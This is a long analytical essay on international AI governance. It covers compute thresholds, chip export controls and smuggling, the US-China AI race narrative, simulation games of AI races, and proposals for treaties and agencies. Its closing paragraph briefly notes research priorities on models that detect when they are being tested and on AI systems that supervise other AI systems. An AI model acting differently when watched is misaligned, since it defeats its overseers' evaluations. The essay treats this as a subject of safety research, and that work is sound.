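Defenders of thresholds can answer that regulators would use them only to choose which models deserve a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. This is a good argument for thresholds as a first filter, but it does not justify a law that exempts models below the line from scrutiny however capable they turn out to be. The Hugging Face case shows that capable models can escape scrutiny this way. Hooker's moving threshold would not fully solve the problem, since an unusually efficient frontier model could still rank low on compute, though her wider index would do more.

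Developers are discussing a different measure for voluntary limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits but saw drawbacks in basing them on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

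### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Export controls are the most forceful use of chips in AI policy so far. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of leading AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues noted that buyers could get around the ban by smuggling chips, using large numbers of weaker chips that were still legal, or renting restricted chips in another country.

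American officials have spent 2026 trying to close such gaps. On 31 May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence even when a subsidiary elsewhere buys the chips. Officials disagreed about whether the law had ever allowed such sales, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

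A new rule of 16 November addresses remote access by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia and Iran to identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because buyers might pass the chips on (Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). The identification requirement closely resembles the customer checks in the 2024 report, but it is meant to restrict a rival country rather than make AI safer everywhere. The rule also gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026)).

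The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid upsetting relations with China. Officials had the legal power to act but seem to have hesitated for diplomatic reasons, and better chip design would not prevent such hesitation.

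Congress is still working on its own measures. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for sales to China, press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, and have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them.

Tracking could rely on inspections and records, or on chips that help verify their own location. A chip would answer a coded message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer would not show where the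 chip was, since network delays are common, and the method would fail if a smuggler extracted the chip's secret key.

Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote rental, because a chip in Malaysia can serve a customer in China without moving. To stop this, a regulator has to know who the customer is, and it will usually learn that from a data centre that profits from the customer's business. Sastry and colleagues saw the same conflict of interest in cloud companies, and thought regulators should decide who gets access while the companies only carry out the decision.

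## Are the United States and China racing to AGI, and what follows from saying so?

Many American politicians and technology executives say that the United States and China are competing to reach AGI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. This race narrative helped to justify export controls on chips, and companies often cite it when they oppose regulation. Researchers at CSER and CFI have criticised it since 2017. They have fairly good evidence that Beijing has not made AGI a national project, though most of it comes from public documents. With co-authors, they have also shown that many promoters of the narrative profit from it. Their evidence that the narrative could push China into a race is much weaker.

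### Talking about a race, running one and winning one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished three kinds of harm. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because politicians who feel rushed have little patience for debates about rules, and researchers who see each other as rivals share less. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance and makes conflict more likely. If one group wins, it may hold more power than anyone else can check.

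Suppose a minister drops a plan for compulsory safety tests because a rival country is supposedly close behind in a race to AGI. If the rival isn't trying to build AGI, the country has given up the tests for nothing. Better information could have prevented that mistake, but it wouldn't stop corner-cutting in a real race, where each side has a reason to hurry and needs some assurance that the other will slow down too.

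Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave were then the executive directors of CSER and CFI respectively, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018). They accepted that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they wanted researchers to find ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. This remedy is modest, because a new description is unlikely to persuade a general who has seen good evidence of a rival's programme.

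*Killer Apps* (2019), from the American defence think tank CNAS, also warned that the idea of an AI arms race was mistaken and created new risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on the Cambridge paper but held that an AI race had, in practice, long been under way. McInerney, at CFI, studied the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI race in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), a subject the 2018 abstract does not mention.

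### The missile gap and the German bomb

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield, then at CSER, and Christian Ruhl presented two earlier races that had turned out to be one-sided.

In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Fearing blackmail or a surprise attack, they called for a rapid build-up. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, later revealed that a 1961 intelligence estimate had counted four such Soviet missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The army and the navy had doubted the supposed "missile gap", but officials sidelined them and kept the true figures secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl think that the build-up was not needed to deter a Soviet attack and that it hastened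 the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

The other case is the atomic bomb. Most of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared that Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late to affect the war. The American project went on to use 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. Soviet spies stole its secrets, so it also sped up the Soviet bomb.

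Belfield and Ruhl thought such sprints are sometimes justified. In their view, the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. They advised collecting intelligence vigorously and assessing it soberly. They expected AI to be particularly prone to false alarms because outsiders cannot easily verify software. A country might even fake an advance, and its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match it.

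Two cases of mistaken fear can't show how often such fears are mistaken. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had expected, and anyone who collected such examples could argue for more alarm. Belfield and Ruhl's reassurance about AI is also out of date. In 2022 they could point to the lead that the United States and its allies had in chips, research and talent, but Chinese models have since become much stronger.

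### From a risky phrase to a "fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), now a chapter in a Springer book. He wrote that the race narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

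He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, then set out the evidence about China in an article for The Wire China. *When the Chips Are Down*, a preprint dated 28 April 2026, is about lobbying in the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI news site Transformer. Liu presented much of the material in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

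These works make three claims, any one of which could be true without the others: that the Chinese state is not pursuing AGI as a national project, that people who say otherwise tend to benefit from saying so, and that the narrative of a race could bring one about.

### Is AGI a national project in China?

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to help the economy and address the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three changed whole economies, but no country gained lasting dominance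 just by having them first.

Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official may use it for software that works in many industries. An American reader could easily mistake a plan to develop such software for a plan to build superhuman machines.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw today's methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. Some leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Few people in Silicon Valley's largest companies share that view. Those companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that more computing power will produce AGI.

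Investment figures are limited evidence of a race to AGI. Zhipu AI, one of China's main AI developers, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But this compares a fairly small company with one of the best-funded in the world, and private fundraising is weak evidence of a government's intentions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China that it will invest 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, in the AI industry. Such a large investment would suit a policy of wide adoption as well as a race.

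Liu also argues that a serious state-led AGI effort would require centralised computing power, and points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise it. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute weakens this argument, because a Chinese company might be able to train a frontier model on chips it already has. But a state trying to overtake the American companies would probably still have to pool chips for research.

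China's support for open-weight models is better evidence that it is not racing to AGI. A government that expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to encourage its companies to give away their best models. But a country that is behind might also support free models to win users from the leader.

A secret Chinese AGI programme would not appear in any public plan, and a few people at the top of the Communist Party make the decisions that matter. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He also said the Party must prepare for unprecedented risks. Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing clearly considers AI important to national security, but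 it might take the same precautions just to protect a valuable industry.

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The claim that China is not racing to AGI can therefore be true only of the state. The state's intentions may not matter much if a Chinese company builds AGI first, because the government could then take control of it.

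By the same standard, it is doubtful that the American government is racing to AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. In both countries, companies say they are pursuing AGI while their governments talk mostly about economic and military strength. But American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones, and American officials describe what they are doing as a race.

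In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China was still not obviously acting, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They saw less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Their judgement relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's own papers, so it does not independently confirm his view. He is probably right about the Chinese state up to the autumn of 2026, although a secret programme might be hard to detect from outside in its first months.

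### The rivalry that does exist

China and the United States can compete in AI without competing for AGI. Software that finds weaknesses in a network or helps to track submarines would matter in a war over Taiwan long before anyone built AGI. Two legal scholars writing for Lawfare argued that this competition has no finish line, because armies go on accumulating dangerous capabilities. They added that rivals quickly copy new AI methods. Both points count against the idea of a single winner, but defence ministries would still have reason to worry.

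The two countries are also competing for users. Chinese open-weight models cost less and can run on weaker chips, and a government or company can run them on its own computers without sending data abroad. A speaker in Columbia SIPA's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2026) expected this to appeal particularly to countries in the Global South. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, as an American alternative to Chinese ones. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

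David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's. China's published plans describe something much closer to this contest for customers than to a contest for AGI. Losing market share is also much less dangerous than losing control of the world, so avoiding it justifies taking smaller risks.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accepted that some rivalry was inevitable. The word "fiction" makes their position sound stronger than it is, so critics may refute a claim the two did not make.

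### Who gains from the race narrative

American worries about an AI race with China began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon found uses for these worries, and Transformer gives examples.

| Year | Who | What they wanted | What they said about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
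| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones |
| 2024 | A website with funding from the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, with funding from Meta | Fewer state laws on AI | State laws would help China to surge ahead |
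| 2025 | OpenAI, on the federal AI Action Plan | More data centres, government use of AI, looser copyright rules | It came up in every proposal, more than 30 times in all |

One official who heard Altman's claim in 2017 concluded that it was a sales pitch. Altman may have believed it, but nine years later there is no public sign of the project he described.

Defence companies that voiced the same fears have won large Pentagon contracts. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This does not prove that the warnings led to the spending,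 since AI was improving rapidly and the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy it.

Companies have also used the race narrative to support opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, arguing that China might overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia wants looser controls and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If people can cite the race in support of either policy, citing it does little to settle which one is better. Officials still have to work out what effects a particular sale would have.

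Industry has had plenty of opportunity to make its case. Leach (2026) found in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that the speakers at a series of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented technology companies. In 2019, the AI Now Institute had already identified the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest voices, so this part of the Cambridge argument is not new. The preprint and Liu's article add a detailed history of who asked for what.

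The race narrative's promoters include politicians as well as salespeople. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have both talked of beating China. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces how American officials who worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China. Among those who profit from the narrative, Responsible Statecraft describes people who want to make money and also sincerely want to keep the American armed forces ahead.

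If a speaker profits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The same caution applies to the critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh's projects with Chinese research leaders would be harder to justify if China were racing to AGI. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's approach to China, according to a disclosure in the article.

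China may gain from American doubts as well. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, writes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, but it may still be correct. Since every side has interests at stake, the evidence about what Beijing is doing matters more than who benefits from describing it.

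### Can talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious warning is that the narrative could become self-fulfilling. If American leaders say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, and act on it, Chinese leaders may decide that they cannot risk coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the more general point that what one side does affects how likely the other is to race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a 2026 anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, another Cambridge body, thought this mattered more than whether the narrative was accurate.

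There are signs of such a reaction. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that American technology controls and China's responses are already reinforcing each other, and that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including over Taiwan. But that is a reaction to the controls, and China would probably resent losing access to chips even if nobody mentioned a race. Evidence that the words alone have an effect is harder to find, though there is one telling anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

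Historians of the Cold War disagree about how far one side's build-up caused the other's. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg 2020) cites work from the 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who denied that the United States had led the Soviet Union into an arms race. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official, so he too has a position to defend. The strategist Colin Gray thought that arms races grew out of each country's circumstances. War on the Rocks recommends three Cold War studies to analysts who take the action-reaction model for granted. If these writers are right, Beijing's decision about AGI will depend more on its economy, its chips and its leaders' beliefs than on speeches in Washington.

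The Cambridge argument also has an internal tension, because the stronger the evidence that China is not racing, the less reason there is to think that American talk easily makes it race. Americans had been talking about an AI race for almost nine years when China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, and the plan still mentioned AGI only cautiously. Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that Chinese leaders, like many others, had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction and will take American talk more seriously now that AI is so much more capable, which is possible but is still a prediction.

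The narrative's effect on the United States is easier to see. Rendall and colleagues note that when calls to slow AI development grew louder in September 2026, the Trump administration was among those who answered that America might lose ground to its competitors. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described this harm in 2018. It comes from talk of a race and does not require China to do anything.

### The case for staying ahead anyway

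Some advocates of racing don't base their case on China having an AGI project today. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI, and that the United States should build a lead before it did. He thought a healthy lead would let America slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, whereas neither country could risk pausing if they were level. Amodei made a similar proposal the same year, in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and then offer to share the benefits on certain conditions.

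This is a better argument than the claim that China is already racing, because it requires only that China might start. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Shortly after publishing the essay, he launched an investment fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Rendall and colleagues objected that the plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking first. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it with bearable losses. The United States would have to use its lead to improve safety, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to. An American monopoly could even help a dictator take power in the United States.

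Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises used to support racing also count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a state has good reason to want it first, but its rivals have equally good reason to risk war to prevent that. The argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, though that person also has less reason to race, because a country could recover from coming second.

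## What could cooperation on AI between rival states look like?

Rival states could share research on AI safety, restrict trade with countries that regulate AI badly, or let international inspectors check their AI projects. American and Chinese scientists already agree on much of the safety research that needs doing. The more ambitious plans are still mostly proposals. The strictest depend on threats to withhold trade or chips, which would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China.

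Governments cannot deal with some of the dangers from AI on their own. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, people in every country can copy them and nobody can take them back. Armies that automate their responses could escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene, yet neither side will want to be the only one that slows down. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) warned that competition could also lead states to invest too little in safety, and they wanted cooperation to start before mistrust became entrenched.

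### Forty-three simulated races

Avin and others have used a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising to explore how an AI race might unfold. Players usually form four teams, one each for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn represents two years, during which the teams negotiate, choose policies and invest in AI research. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

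*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Ross Gruetzemacher works at Wichita State University and is affiliated with CSER. Most games had 8 to 12 players and five conference games had 20 to 60, which implies roughly 400 to 750 players in all.

In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. The Chinese government and its company effectively played as one team, while American companies more often deceived their government. Spying was common, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying that AI because of safety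 concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game.

Good outcomes nearly always needed coordination between competitors, and a pause earlier in development often helped. The facilitators came to think that a treaty must also guarantee the losing side's independence and form of government. Otherwise, that side may see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence and attack first.

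These games are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how likely it is. They start with a race already under way, so they cannot show whether one exists in reality. The designers made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so the rules partly explain why governments were slow. The rules also made cheating harder the more effort players put into verification. The three facilitators designed the game, decided its results and co-wrote the article, and they filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

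Most players came from Europe and North America, so the finding that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States reflects how they imagine Chinese leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because they chose it freely and many knew the risks, but they had nothing real to lose if the AI proved unsafe.

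### Is the obstacle misunderstanding or conflicting interests?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were more optimistic about cooperation than the games would suggest. They argued that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between East and West comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. Three of the five worked at Cambridge and two, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, at Chinese institutions. They drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

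Their best example is the translation of China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries by 2030. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may also have been wrong by a factor of ten.

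Other misunderstandings concerned values. Western writers often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was several separate schemes. Many also assumed that China cared little about data privacy, yet its government banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect personal data. Chinese scholars tended to treat the United States as typical of the West and overlook Europe's stricter rules.

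Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues added that states with different values can still support the same rule for different reasons. Stix and Maas recommended this approach within the AI community. One objection is that such rules may have too little content to be meaningful. The group replied that a rule is stronger if several philosophical traditions support it, as both Western and Buddhist thought can support human rights.

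They made four main recommendations for academics:

- Set up joint research, for instance on what people in different cultures hope and fear from AI.
- Publish important papers and policies in several languages.
- Move major conferences between continents, which would also spread the burden of travel and visas.
- Create exchange programmes for doctoral students and junior researchers.

These measures are useful and need few resources, but states may understand each other well and still want incompatible things. Suppose two states must each choose between testing AI carefully and rushing, and each gets 3 points if both test carefully. If a state gets only 2 points for rushing while the other tests, because of the danger of an accident, neither has a reason to rush unless it expects the other to. Correcting a false belief about the rival may then be enough to keep both testing. If rushing alone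 is worth 4 points, because the winner gains power over the loser, each has a reason to rush even if it understands the other perfectly. Both then need inspections and penalties that bring the value of rushing alone below 3 points.

Autonomous weapons look more like the second case, because better translation would not change the states' positions. Countries with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them.

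The group anticipated this objection and answered that networks of experts had influenced powerful states before, on nuclear arms control and the ozone layer. It also cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which is a weaker example now that Google works for the Pentagon again. Arms control is a stronger example, but those experts were advising two governments that both had good reason to fear nuclear war.

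Experts can change what leaders think their interests are. A leader who expects the first AGI to bring lasting dominance will want to rush, while one who expects a rushed system to escape control will not. Safety research that both sides trust could therefore reduce conflicts of interest as well as misunderstandings, provided it finds serious danger.

### A UN regime without penalties

In February 2019, four researchers at CSER and three at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent advice to a UN panel on digital cooperation. *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a dedicated UN regime for AI, which could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organisation or a smaller body under the General Assembly.

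Kemp and colleagues suggested three components. A coordinator would align the rules on AI already emerging in shipping, road traffic and other fields, and would start negotiations on neglected subjects such as cyberwarfare. An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quicker reports on urgent matters. A research organisation would use public money to build AI for goals such as sustainable development and to study safer techniques.

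Under the plan, other groups would vote alongside states, as employers and workers do in the International Labour Organisation. The plan has no inspections or penalties, so a state that ignored the rules would risk little more than criticism. Their absence makes the plan easier for powerful states to accept but much less useful for restraining them. The international regulator that 400 scientists called for in October 2026 would need powers the plan lacks.

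The panel was the most achievable part, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly did create a scientific panel on AI. But a review every three years now looks too slow. Scientists met to revise the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research, just over a year after its first version.

### One central body or many?

Three of the seven people behind the UN proposal soon took a more cautious view. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to ask whether one body should govern AI, and compares the options on six points. Kemp was at CSER, and Cihon and Maas were then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

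| Consideration | Which it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules |
| Cost and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain countries and campaigners with few staff |
| Speed and flexibility | Many bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months; from 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months |
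| Wide membership or strict rules | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Choice of forum | Either | Campaigners left a stalled forum and won a landmine treaty, but rich states also moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN body that developing countries preferred |
| Coordination | Either | Separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

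Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than having many separate ones. A bad one could fail to act while blocking anything better, and its public collapse might discredit later attempts. They suggested guarding against this with regular renegotiation, expiry dates for rules, and separate modules that states could join one at a time.

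For the time being, they wanted someone to monitor the existing bodies, perhaps an observatory at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It would look for contradictory rules, active cooperation, and signs that the bodies were filling gaps without being told to. This is sensible, but they did not say how much contradiction or how many gaps would justify a central body, so governments could go on monitoring indefinitely.

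The comparison is also of little help in understanding rivalry. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that the WTO and its sister institutions became powerful with American support, so they may have succeeded more because a dominant state backed them than because they were centralised. No single state could give an AI body the same backing if the United States and China disagreed about it.

### Certifying countries and refusing their goods

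*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a regime with a penalty. Ó hÉigeartaigh, at CFI, was the only Cambridge author among the 12, two of whom worked for Microsoft.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's oversight of AI meets common standards. The organization would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. Certified states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries.

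Suppose a country fails an audit of its AI oversight because its regulator never examines developers. Other states could refuse to import its software, or cars that a manufacturer in a third country had designed with it. The country's exporters would lose money and press their government to improve its oversight. Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can refuse new routes to airlines from a country that falls short of the agency's standards.

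Certifying countries has practical advantages. International inspectors would mostly deal with regulators, so they would need to see fewer of a company's secrets. Each member would enforce the penalty at its own border, so there would be no need for a world police force.

The ban would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, where it would matter most. Members could refuse goods from a small economy at little cost, but refusing everything with American or Chinese AI in its supply chain would hurt them badly. A customs officer also can't tell from looking at a car which AI system helped to design it, so the ban would depend on paperwork that manufacturers could falsify. The states would have to reconcile the ban with the WTO's principle of treating all members equally. And because the regime covers only civilian AI, a government could pass its inspection and still run a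 dangerous military project.

### Chips in exchange for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out a design that relies on controlling an input rather than a product. The design combines four institutions, two of them modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons.

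The first institution is domestic regulation based on compute. Developers of the largest models might need a risk assessment and approval before training, data centres would report how customers used them, and a regulator could stop an unsafe release. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and make them consistent.

A Secure Chips Agreement would penalize states without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing advanced chips. This is easier to enforce than a ban on goods, because officials can count chips, whereas AI leaves no visible trace in most products. But the threat weakens as China learns to make its own advanced chips and as training becomes more efficient.

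The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Belfield argued that it could have significant advantages over projects led by big technology companies or individual states. A joint project could end much of the competition among American companies, which Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the main race to AGI.

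However, the joint project fits badly with the Cambridge critique of racing. Belfield himself had warned that the United States twice raced against rivals who were not really competing. An American-led alliance that built the most advanced AI while controlling everyone else's chips could give China a strong reason to start its own national project. The alliance would also resemble Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, except that Belfield's plan includes an inspection agency.

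The plan would be less threatening if China could qualify for chips by regulating its developers and admitting inspectors. Current American export controls don't allow this, since they apply to Chinese companies however well China regulates AI. China would also want to inspect the allied project, which the United States might find very hard to accept. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising would add that China needs a guarantee of its independence in case the allies succeed.

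Cooperation between allies is the easiest to start, but that is a problem if inspections of AI never follow. On 12 December 2025 the United States and six other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on secure technology supply chains, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). This is a supply partnership, not a joint AI project or a safety treaty, but it shows that allies can organise around chips without first agreeing on how to inspect AI.

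### Scientists' agreements and official talks

Cambridge's cooperation with China has been academic. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) brought together researchers from Cambridge, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University, according to the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes joint workshops and a series of translations on AI ethics and governance, so the group acted on some of its own recommendations. The effect of this work on governments is doubtful, as Gabbott wrote in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* about two and a half years later that the paper had received surprisingly little attention outside academic circles.

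Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-chair at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which brings him closer to Chinese policymakers. At the July 2025 conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. It could give China and developing countries more influence, but it could also become a rival to Western institutions. Cihon and colleagues described this kind of competition between forums.

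The Singapore Consensus involves many more people. Scientists, companies and officials first met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, and again on 18 and 19 May 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge was one of three lead writers, though his role does not make it a CSER project.

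The 2025 version covered risk assessment, safer development and the control of systems after deployment. The 2026 version adds preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also prioritises testing models that can detect when they are being tested, and checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it.

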